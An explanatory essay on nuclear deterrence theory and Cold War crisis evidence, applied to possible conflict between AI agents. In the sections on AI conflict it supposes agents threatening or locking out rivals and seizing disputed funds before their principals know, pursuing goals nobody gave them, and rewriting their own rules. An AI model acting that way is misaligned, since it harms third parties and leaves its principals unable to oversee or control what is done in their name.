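# Nuclear deterrence and Cold War crises as lessons for conflict between AI systems

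## The basics of nuclear deterrence and of AI conflict

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening a nuclear response to it. The United States and the Soviet Union practised it against each other from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. In that time governments and strategists developed a large body of theory and practice about threats, accidents and bargaining between rivals able to destroy each other. Some of it may apply to artificial intelligence (AI), because people, companies and states with conflicting interests are letting AI systems make more and more of their decisions. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, calls deterrence theory the richest body of strategic thought available on such matters as mutual vulnerability and escalation, though it considers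 the nuclear analogy imperfect.

Six dates give the outline of the period:

- **1945:** The United States tests the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in July and drops two on Japan in August.
- **1949:** The Soviet Union tests its own bomb in Kazakhstan, which ends the American monopoly.
- **1962:** The United States discovers Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments spend thirteen days close to war.
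- **1972:** Washington and Moscow sign a treaty limiting missile defences, an interim agreement that freezes the number of missile launchers, and an agreement on avoiding incidents between their navies.
- **1983:** A Soviet warning system falsely reports incoming American missiles in September; in November a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, prompts Soviet military precautions whose seriousness historians still dispute.
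- **1991:** The two sides sign the START I treaty, which cuts their long-range nuclear forces, and the Soviet Union dissolves in December.

### Threats and strikes

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harmful consequences. On 22 October 1962, for example, President Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted deterrence with "compellence", a word he coined for using a threat to make someone do something or undo what they have done. Kennedy used compellence during the same crisis when he pressed the Soviet government to remove the missiles it had already brought to Cuba.

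Deterring and compelling differ in who has to move first. A state that deters prepares its threat and waits, if possible forever. A state that compels usually has to start something, such as a blockade or a bombing campaign, and keep it going until the other side gives way, so it must choose an action it can itself endure for that long. It also needs a deadline. Without one, in Schelling's words, the action is only "a posture, or a ceremony with no consequences". *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001) recounts that in June 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers until December to negotiate a German peace treaty, with neutral status for West Berlin. They did not comply, and in October he waived the deadline.

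Both kinds of threat also include a promise not to act if the other side complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if he believes he will be safe standing still. A government that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back and may have reason to attack at once. Much of nuclear strategy therefore concerns the order in which the two sides strike.

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's means of hitting back. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Carl Kaysen, a Kennedy aide, proposed contingency planning for a limited strike on the few long-range missiles the Soviet Union then had. Burr explains that the existing war plan called for thousands of nuclear weapons, and Kaysen wanted the president to have an option that would kill fewer people. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a first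 strike. That October, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric publicly claimed that the United States had this capability, telling business leaders that an enemy who brought American retaliation into play would be committing "an act of self-destruction".

Mutually assured destruction, or MAD, is the condition in which both sides have second-strike capability, so neither gains by attacking. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* summarises the thinking of Robert McNamara, who headed the department under Kennedy and Johnson. He wanted a "clear and unmistakable ability to destroy the attacker as a viable society", which he called "assured destruction". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), the critic Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute added the word "mutual" in 1969 to point out that neither country would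 survive and to produce an unflattering acronym.

MAD rests on mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side is exposed to the other's retaliation, whether or not it approves of the situation. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why he thought missile defences were destabilising. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive (2021), a research institute that publishes declassified records. In the Archive's reading, both governments kept seeking a strategic advantage during this period, and neither would settle for an inferior position.

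Crisis stability is the absence of an incentive to strike first when war seems possible. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber and missile force, described such an incentive in September 1961. He advised Kennedy that if general atomic war was inevitable, the United States should strike first, once it had located the key Soviet nuclear targets. Power could give this advice without wanting war, because it rested on the belief that war was coming and that the side that struck first would fare better.

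The last term is brinkmanship, which means bargaining by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Kennedy's statement of October 1962 is again an example. Schelling argued that merely announcing such a policy must have made it somewhat more likely that a single nuclear explosion in the hemisphere would set off a full-scale war, a risk that Americans faced as much as Russians did. A government can apply pressure this way even when nobody believes that it would start a war on purpose. Schelling watched governments practice brinkmanship and tried to define it more clearly. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) points out that he neither invented the name nor inspired the practice, though he is sometimes credited with the whole idea.

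### Why a small advantage in striking first is dangerous

Two rivals can both prefer peace to any war and still attack each other. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND Corporation paper, Schelling (1958) asked whether this could happen to rational players who understood their predicament. The version of the argument in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) uses a simple game in which each side either waits or attacks. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and a war that both start at the same moment is worth 0. A side that attacks while the other waits gets *h*, and its victim loses *h*. In each cell of the table, A's result comes first.

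| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −*h*, *h* |
| **A attacks** | *h*, −*h* | 0, 0 |

Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will attack. A's expected payoff is (1 − *p*) − *ph* if it waits and (1 − *p*)*h* if it attacks, so waiting is better as long as *p* is less than 1 − *h*.

Suppose striking first gains nothing, so *h* is 0. Waiting is then better than attacking whenever *p* is below 1. Even if A thinks an attack is 90 percent likely, it has no reason to start the war.

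Schelling used *h* = 0.5, which makes a successful surprise attack worth half as much as peace. Neither side has any basic motive for war, but both can tolerate less fear of an attack than when *h* was 0. If A puts the chance of an attack by B at 20 percent, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so A waits. At 60 percent, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so A attacks. B can do the same calculation and knows what A will do, so B attacks as well, and each ends up with 0 instead of 1. The rivals want peace as much as they did when *h* was 0, but the danger depends on the size of the gain from a surprise attack. At *h* = 0.1, attacking is rational only if a side puts the chance of being attacked above 90 percent, while at *h* = 0.9 the threshold is 10 percent.

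Schelling deliberately left open where the initial fear of attack comes from. The other leader might be irrational or secretly prefer war, or somebody might launch the force by mistake. Schelling had expected suspicion to feed on itself, with each round of "he thinks we think he'll attack" adding a little to the danger, but he found that this does not happen between calculating players. Either the original chance of an attack is large enough to make at least one side strike, in which case both do, or it is too small and both hold back. The danger need only come from one player. For example, if B has an 80 percent chance of attacking irrationally and A only 20 percent, A strikes in self-defence, and B strikes because it foresees this.

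That result depends on a strong assumption, which Schelling stated, that both players can see the payoffs and the basic chances of attack. It also requires that each side decides whether to attack. Schelling also considered players whose fear makes them more likely to attack, as it does a nervous man with a gun, and in that case the spiral of suspicion returns. A warning system can produce the same effect. A government that fears a surprise attack may set its system to respond to weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely, and this gives the rival more to fear. It seems plausible that many AI systems would behave more like the warning system than like the calculating player, since a program that acts whenever its estimate of a threat passes a set level works in the same way.

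Because *h* endangers both sides, a country may benefit from making its own surprise attack less likely to succeed. Schelling thought that it should even be willing to pay for improvements to its enemy's alert system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other benefits from buying it for him. Second-strike capability also affects *h*, because the more of its retaliatory force a country can expect to keep after an attack, the less the attacker gains by going first.

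### Three relationships that people run together

Writers who apply these ideas to AI often have different situations in mind, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

**States and companies compete over AI and may attack each other's projects.** A government might steal a rival's model or sabotage its data centres. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten such sabotage to deter any bid for AI dominance. How closely this resembles the nuclear case depends largely on how much a country gains by being first. The Modern War Institute treats it as a serious possibility that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field, would let the first country to get it disable an enemy's command systems. But it also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who finds that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity,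 take years or decades to spread through an economy, so being first may bring less than people expect.

Rivals may also be unable to tell who is ahead. In 1949 British and American aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive samples from the Soviet atomic test, but some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the evidence. The Institute doubts that any similar method would detect the arrival of superintelligence.

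**Armed forces use AI inside military or nuclear command.** The parties are still states and the weapons are often the old ones, but software now makes some of the judgements. The Institute cites an estimate that the American network for nuclear command, control and communications has more than 250 separate systems. General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Governments commonly promise to keep a human in the loop, but Herbert Lin of Stanford University has observed that such phrases lack a clear definition, and it is often unclear whether they cover assessing early-warning information. In the game above, AI in command mostly changes *p*. Better detection could lower the chance of an attack by mistake, while a system that works too fast for people to supervise could raise it.

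**In AI conflict, AI agents threaten, bargain with or harm each other.** An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions over many steps, with limited human direction. It usually acts for a person, company or state, called its principal. For example, two shipping companies might each leave their scheduling to an agent. One agent could threaten to block the other's access to a port unless the other agent gives up a contract, and could carry out the threat before anyone at either company knew of the dispute. An agent might also pursue a goal that no principal gave it.

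Cold War theory offers little direct help with that last possibility. The Modern War Institute notes that even the imagined doomsday machine of the Cold War was a rudimentary object, not an actor that might have a will of its own. Keeping nuclear weapons safe meant controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. Deterrence also requires that the other party have something to lose. It was fairly obvious what a government had to lose, but it is not at all obvious what an AI agent does, and the answer may depend on whether the agent faithfully serves its principal.

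Conflict between AI agents, the main subject here, has no historical record comparable to the Cold War's. Researchers have begun to test language models in simulated crises, but most of the evidence has to come from rivalry between states and from automation in military command. Whether that evidence applies to AI agents depends mainly on three differences between them and governments.

- **Speed:** Soviet crews in 1961 needed between five minutes and three hours to launch a missile, by an estimate that Burr cites from a report to Kennedy, whereas an AI agent could act on a warning before any person had read it.
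- **Transparency:** No government could look inside its rival's mind, but one AI agent might be able to inspect another's code or the record of its reasoning, if anyone can interpret what is there.
- **Self-modification:** An AI agent may be able to rewrite its own goals and rules, or its principal may do so for it, and a promise made by the earlier version need not bind the later one.

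## How much the nuclear record proves

A Cold War practice is worth copying only if it worked, and specialists on the period disagree about which practices did. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other. Some scholars credit deterrence, while others think that the people and machines controlling the weapons failed often and that luck kept those failures from leading to nuclear war.

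### Deterrence or luck

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case for deterrence. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) pointed out that by 1980 the major states had gone 35 years without a general war, while only 21 years had separated the two world wars. Meanwhile, colonial empires had broken up, alliances had formed and loosened, and weapons had changed quickly. Waltz thought a peace that survived all this needed an explanation, and he looked for it in two things that were new since 1945, nuclear weapons and a world with two great powers instead of several.

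Waltz argued that nuclear weapons limit what an attacker can hope to gain. The closer an attacker comes to a large victory, the more likely the victim is to retaliate, so only small gains are safe to pursue, and those are rarely worth the risk. High stakes also make governments careful. Waltz contrasted the Cuban crisis with 1853 and 1854, when Britain and France expected an easy win and blundered into the Crimean War with little information. He also thought nuclear rivals could judge each other's strength more easily than earlier powers could. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, but one side's better missile does not make the other side's missiles useless, because missiles do not have to fight each other.

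Waltz later debated Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book named after the 1981 paper. Sagan argues that the organisations that handle the weapons are far less careful than the states Waltz describes. They work by routine, pursue their own interests and have reasons to hide mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents in the American nuclear forces, Sagan also showed how a safety measure could add a danger. In January 1968 a bomber was monitoring the air base at Thule, Greenland, to confirm that its warning radar was still standing, when it crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the base, American commanders would have lost the radar and the bomber at the same moment, just as they would have in a Soviet attack.

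Weiner (2023) observes that accounts of such incidents usually treat them as proof that deterrence fails "safe", because calmer people prevail or a technical safeguard works. Weiner contrasts this with the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas's view that luck accounts for the outcome. Pelopidas also warns, in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), that overconfidence about controlling nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. A government that credits its own skill for a lucky escape will presumably run the same risk again.

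Waltz answered such arguments by saying that anyone can imagine ways for a nuclear war to start, but a list of possibilities does not show how likely any of them is. He found it odd that so many writers took a happy nuclear past as grounds for expecting an unhappy future. Sagan's side can reply that fear of retaliation deters deliberate attacks but not accidents. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, since Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That is hard on Waltz, because a single nuclear war would refute the claim that deterrence never fails, but not the claim that nuclear weapons make war less likely.

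Whether an incident is evidence for deterrence depends on what kept it from escalating. An officer who hesitates over a warning because he dreads starting a nuclear war shows the caution that Waltz described, but it is only chance when a bomber crashes on the sea ice instead of the radar station. The record contains both kinds of incident. Deterrence may well explain why no government chose nuclear war without explaining why no accident caused one.

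Nuclear weapons may not have kept the peace between the superpowers. They were only one of two causes Waltz named for the long peace, and there is no historical case with just one of those causes to compare it with. John Mueller (1988), in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the memory of the Second World War would have kept the superpowers from fighting each other even without nuclear weapons.

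### What 77 years without a nuclear war can show

One could try to avoid these arguments by counting the years without a nuclear war. There have been 77 since the Soviet test of 1949, which gave a second state the bomb. If every year carries the same independent risk *p*, the probability of 77 years without a nuclear war is (1 − *p*)⁷⁷. The table gives this probability for three values of *p*. Its third column concerns survivorship bias, which is discussed below.

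| Yearly risk | Probability of no war in 77 years | The same, if half of all nuclear wars would leave nobody to count | Probability of a war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 96% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 68% | 63% |
| 3% | 10% | 31% | 95% |

The record is only twice as probable at an annual risk of 0.1 percent as at 1 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by two to one. This evidence is weak, but the difference between the risks is very important, because a nuclear war in the next century is probable at the higher risk and improbable at the lower one.

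Statisticians often ask instead how high a risk could be before the record becomes surprising. The 95 percent upper bound is the yearly risk at which 77 quiet years would have had only a 5 percent probability. Setting (1 − *p*)⁷⁷ equal to 0.05 gives a bound of 3.8 percent. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials in which nothing has happened, gives almost the same answer, 3.9 percent. (The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) The record therefore counts against a yearly risk much above 4 percent and is compatible with anything below it. Ruling out a risk of 1 percent by the same standard would take 298 quiet years, lasting until 2247.

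These figures assume that the risk was the same every year, but it was almost certainly higher in 1962 than in 1995. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was one in three in 1962 and 0.1 percent in every other year. The probability of avoiding war throughout the period would then be 62 percent, which is higher than it would be with a steady 1 percent annual risk, so the uneven history fits the evidence better. The number of years without nuclear war limits how high the total risk can have been, but it doesn't show how that risk was spread over the period. If most of it fell in a few crises, what people did in those weeks deserves more study than the routine of the other years. The past average is also a poor guide to the present because there are now more nuclear states.

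Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a risk only from the cases that survived it. A war that killed everyone would have left nobody to do this calculation, so anyone doing it was bound to find that no such war had happened, however likely it was. The bias is only partial, because many possible nuclear wars would have left many survivors, and none of those wars happened either. The third column assumes, arbitrarily, that half of all nuclear wars would leave no survivors. It gives the probability that someone still alive to check would find no nuclear war in the record, which at a yearly risk of 3 percent is 31 percent instead of 10 percent. Philosophers disagree about whether to make this correction, but it can only weaken the case for a low risk.

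### Whether nuclear threats make others give way

There have been no nuclear wars to study, but there have been many attempts at compellence. *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017) examines 210 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. States sometimes made threats jointly, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in about fifty of these pairs. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force.

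Nuclear challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for non-nuclear challengers. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, it succeeded 16 percent of the time. After Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, the predicted success rates were 29 percent with nuclear weapons and 41 percent without. That gap is too uncertain to show that nuclear weapons made challengers less likely to succeed, but there is no sign that they helped.

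Their explanation starts from what challengers usually want, such as territory, hostages or a change of policy. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city but cannot capture it intact or free a hostage. Using one would bring a huge diplomatic backlash, and the challenger's own survival is seldom at stake, so the target has good reason to doubt the threat. The American nuclear arsenal did not get the spy ship *Pueblo* back from North Korea after its capture in 1968, or free the embassy hostages taken in Iran in 1979.

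Kroenig (2013) seems to contradict this. He examined 52 pairings of nuclear states from 20 crises and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He explains this in terms of brinkmanship. Both sides dread a nuclear war, but the one with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in it, so it can let the shared risk rise a little higher before giving in. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, Charles Glaser replied that Kroenig had not overcome the older analysis of superiority under MAD, which holds that a government that stands to lose its whole society gains little from being able to kill more people in return.

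The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Kroenig compared nuclear states with each other, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear challengers with non-nuclear ones. A larger arsenal might give a state an advantage over a nuclear rival even if nuclear states in general do no better than others.

The two studies also count different events. Kroenig took his crises from the International Crisis Behavior dataset, and Sechser and Fuhrmann object that roughly 85 percent of its entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American transport planes carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The dataset lists this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither government had demanded anything of the other. Kroenig defended the dataset on the political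 science blog Duck of Minerva, saying that scholars have long accepted it and that his result held up under many tests.

The link between nuclear superiority and winning crises has held up less well in later studies. Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin reanalysed the same collection of crises, added more recent ones, and varied how large a lead counts as superiority. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023), having even one more weapon is associated with winning, but the advantage disappeared in crises where one side had at least twice as many weapons as the other. Where the ratio was at least eighteen to one, the weaker side deterred its opponent 82 percent of the time. Fanlo and Sukin suggest that weaker states show more resolve because their survival may depend on it. But there are fewer crises at each higher ratio, so the figures for very lopsided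 cases deserve little weight. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability, Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that an arsenal's ability to survive an attack mattered more than its size. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions of any kind from so small a sample.

Few of the cases in either study involved a nuclear threat. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten nuclear threats since 1945 that demanded a change from the other side. They judged three of them successful: the American threat to Japan after Hiroshima, the American demand over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China during the border conflict of 1969. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the Soviet threats to Britain and France over Suez in 1956 as successes because both countries withdrew, but Downes and Glaser count Suez as a failure because the two very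 likely withdrew for other reasons. With only ten cases, counting Suez as a success would raise the success rate from 30 to 40 percent.

A deeper problem is that states choose when to threaten and how much to ask for. Another contributor to Duck of Minerva imagined a strong state that demands 90 percent of whatever is in dispute and a weak one that demands 30 percent. If each succeeds half the time, the strong state gains three times as much despite the equal success rate. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested one form of this problem, that nuclear states might pick harder fights, and found the opposite. Only 51 percent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of other challengers' demands. This comparison doesn't measure how much each state demanded.

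Targets also choose whether to stay in a crisis. A government that expects a nuclear threat and is not prepared to face it can give way early, so those that remain when the threat arrives tend to be determined. Downes and Glaser (2026) conclude in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that nobody can predict the winner of such crises by comparing the two arsenals. The balance of weapons matters more when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan in 1945. This seems the most convincing reading of the limited record. Nuclear threats have occasionally made an opponent give way, but there is no good evidence that having a bigger arsenal reliably does so.

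### A test for carrying a lesson over

Policymakers often choose historical comparisons badly. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decision to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Officials relied heavily on a comparison with the Korean War, which resembled Vietnam on the surface, and they kept using it even after the diplomat George Ball pointed out the differences. Because China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border, officials also preferred gradual bombing of North Vietnam to a heavier campaign that might bring China in again.

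In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommended writing down the likenesses and differences between two situations before relying on a comparison, and separating what is known from what is presumed. One of their cases was the swine flu scare of 1976, when a soldier's death reminded American officials of the 1918 flu epidemic. The government vaccinated some 40 million people, but no epidemic followed.

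The same discipline can be applied to AI agents by naming the mechanism that is supposed to have worked, listing the conditions it needed, and checking whether the agents in question meet each one. In Waltz's argument for deterrence, the mechanism is that a possible attacker holds back because it expects the punishment to outweigh the gain.

| Condition | Nuclear rivals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
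| The attacker has something to lose | Cities, and the government's own survival | Unclear: an agent may be indifferent to shutdown or have copies elsewhere, though its principal usually has something at stake |
| The victim can still punish after the attack | Yes, once both had forces that could survive | Depends on whether one agent can cut off another's computers and accounts in a single move |
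| The victim knows whom to punish | Seldom in doubt with two great powers | Harder with many agents, any of which might act through another's account |
| Each side can judge the other's strength | Fairly well, since new missiles did not make old ones useless | An update can change an agent overnight, though inspecting its code might help |
| High stakes make the decision-maker careful | Often, when leaders had days to think | An agent may act in seconds, and need not become more careful as the stakes rise |

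On this evidence, the lesson applies better to principals than to agents. If the two shipping companies described earlier both know that sabotage will cost them money and bring them before a court, each has reason to restrain its own agent. A threat aimed only at the agent might have no effect.

The finding that compellence rarely worked for nuclear states applies less well to AI agents. Nuclear threats often failed because carrying them out would have been ruinous and would not have delivered what was demanded. An AI agent's threat may have neither weakness. If an agent can lock a rival out of a booking system, or take the disputed funds directly, carrying out the threat does it little harm and may also get it what it demanded. The nuclear record is therefore no reason to expect compellence to fail between agents.

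Speed also changes what counts as an acceptable risk. If a group of agents had ten thousand disputes a day, even one disaster per million disputes would mean a disaster about every hundred days. Cold War history could never establish a rate that low. None of Kroenig's 20 crises ended in nuclear war, which gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 14 percent on the risk of nuclear war per crisis. Experiments could come closer, because people can run the same agents through a dispute many times. By the rule of three, three million trials without a disaster would put the 95 percent upper bound at one in a million, provided the trials resemble the disputes the agents will face.

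## Making retaliation survive a first strike

In 1951 the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for it under contract, some questions about its bombers. A team led by the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter studied where to base them. It found that, under the existing plans, a Soviet surprise attack could wreck most of the force on the ground. The bombers could retaliate for an attack on almost any other target, but if they were attacked first, too few might survive to retaliate.

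### The bombers on the ground

In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) examined the American plan for basing bombers in 1956. About 1,600 medium bombers and reconnaissance planes would be based in the United States in peacetime and move to about 70 overseas bases once war began. The overseas bases were close to the targets, which saved fuel, but also close to Soviet bombers. Five-sixths of them were within 100 miles of the sea, so submarines could attack them with hardly any warning. A single mass attack on the United States could also destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers if the Soviet Union used 120 atomic bombs against the bomber force. With adequate warning, losses would fall below 20 percent because the planes could leave in time.

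The team preferred to keep the bombers in the United States and let them land overseas only briefly, to refuel. Refuelling in the air would have removed the need to land overseas at all, but tankers were expensive, and a campaign against Soviet industry would have cost more than three times as much as with refuelling on the ground.

The team also wanted an automatic order for crews to leave their bases whenever the number of unidentified aircraft on radar passed a set level. The level could be low enough to send crews up by mistake two or three times a year. This was tolerable because leaving the base and setting off to attack were separate steps in the team's plan, so a false alarm would waste little more than fuel.

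Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, warned that these measures would be useless against long-range missiles, which would arrive with essentially no warning. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) therefore added shelters for aircraft, since early missiles would often miss by too much to break one open. It recommended some fifty measures in all, costing about 5 percent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence.

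RAND also explained why a bigger bomber force was no substitute for a protected one. If the United States had a large but unprotected force, the enemy "could win if and only if he struck first", which would give him a strong reason to do so. In Schelling's game, such a force gives the other side a large *h*.

### From bombers to silos and submarines

Wohlstetter (1958) took the argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which attacked the common belief that nuclear weapons on both sides were enough to prevent war. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand nuclear missiles and the United States only ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs, aggression would be folly. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate places in extremely strong shelters, a bomber's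 chance of surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million.

He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. A force that fails at any one of them does not deter, so the enemy can concentrate on the hurdle the force is least able to clear.

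The simplest protection is dispersal, which means spreading the force over more places. It can require the attacker to launch a larger attack that is easier to detect, but Wohlstetter thought it too expensive to rely on alone. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile costing about 16 million could destroy it. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he estimated the cost ratio at roughly ten to one in the attacker's favour.

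Wohlstetter expected two new missiles, Minuteman and Polaris, to do well at surviving an attack. Minuteman burned solid fuel, so it could stand ready in an underground silo, and submarines carried Polaris out to sea. But he saw problems with the later steps of retaliation. The enemy might jam a submarine's communications or destroy the headquarters that gave it orders. Both missiles were also small, which left less room for devices to confuse defences. He calculated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters, but that it would take about 60 if the city had good shelters.

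Wohlstetter feared that the United States might lose its ability to deter at some point in the 1960s. In 1961, however, the Soviet Union had so few long-range missiles that Kaysen could propose planning a strike against them. Wohlstetter had misjudged which side would be vulnerable first, but his reasoning also explains why the Soviet force was in danger.

According to McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers underground, 656 missile launchers on 41 submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers, roughly 40 percent of them on high alert. Most of the submarines were at sea at any time. To prevent missile retaliation, an attacker would have had to both find the submarines and destroy the silos.

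### Counting the weapons that arrive

The size of a retaliatory strike can be estimated by multiplying three numbers: the weapons a country has before the attack, the share that survive it, and the share of survivors that work and reach their targets. If a country has 200 weapons, 10 percent survive, and 80 percent of those work and reach their targets, then 16 weapons arrive (200 × 0.1 × 0.8).

Whether 16 is enough depends on how much damage would deter the attacker. McNamara's department set the standard as the ability to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on this policy reports what two of his analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, wrote about the weapons required.

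| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |

By this standard, 16 delivered warheads are far too few. To deliver even 100 at the same survival rate, the country would need 1,250 weapons instead of 200, or it could keep its 200 and raise the share that survive from 10 to 62.5 percent. When few weapons survive, protecting them is often cheaper than building more, which is why RAND thought the last 5 percent of the budget so important.

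The criterion for assured destruction had a weaker basis than the arithmetic. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), McNamara first asked for the ability to destroy 25 to 30 percent of the Soviet population and two-thirds of industry. The blog quotes McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, as saying that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find that number "acceptably large". Some in the Air Force wanted as many as 10,000. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes William Kaufmann, who advised McNamara, as saying in 1996 that assured destruction was mainly a device to fend off the Air Force. None of this shows how much damage Soviet leaders would have risked. Wohlstetter pointed out that their country had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, while Rovere thought ten bombs would deter anyone sane.

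The average number of weapons that arrive can also mislead. An average of sixteen might mean that about a tenth of the force reliably survives every attack, or that everything survives one time in ten and nothing survives the other nine. A cautious attacker would fear both forces, but a desperate one might gamble on the second. RAND recalled that in 1941 American officers thought an attack was too risky for Japan, while Japanese planners were debating whether the odds at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 for or against them. Japan attacked even though most of the planners thought the odds were against them.

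### Whether AI could find the hidden weapons

Silos are built to withstand attack, but their locations are known, so more accurate missiles threaten them directly. Mobile missiles and submarines survive because the attacker doesn't know where they are. AI could help find them because it is good at detecting faint patterns in large amounts of data.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described how AI might help an attacker find the missiles and submarines a country would use to retaliate. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software trained on pictures of the trucks could greatly reduce the area to search and bombard. At sea, AI might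 combine sonar with magnetic sensors and with radar that searches for a submarine's wake. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* adds that AI could direct swarms of uncrewed vessels to follow submarines on patrol.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani still expect deterrence to hold. Seawater blocks nearly all radar, and the oceans are growing noisier while submarines grow quieter. A defender can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks or play recordings of a submarine underwater, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's. The attacker would also have to destroy nearly everything at once, without having rehearsed against the real targets. If ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 percent. A single surviving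 submarine could carry up to 200 warheads.

AI may also more directly help the side hiding its weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist's view that AI could improve military deception and so act as a "fog of war machine". Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the technologies that threaten missile submarines can also protect them from the vessels hunting them.

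Sanchez gives the most reassuring technical assessment in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, which examines quantum sensors, satellites, acoustics and AI. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, offered a real gain in detection, and that the gain was incremental. This conclusion applies to submarines that are survivable now. Cote (2019) warns against generalising, because survival depends on whose submarines they are and who is looking for them. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic.

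*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. If AI did most of the design and engineering, a country with a large lead could afford dense constellations of radar satellites, underwater drones and missile defences all at once. Its rival could add silos and submarines, but each might cost more to build than to defeat. AI would then shift Wohlstetter's exchange ratio in the attacker's favour by making the attack cheaper.

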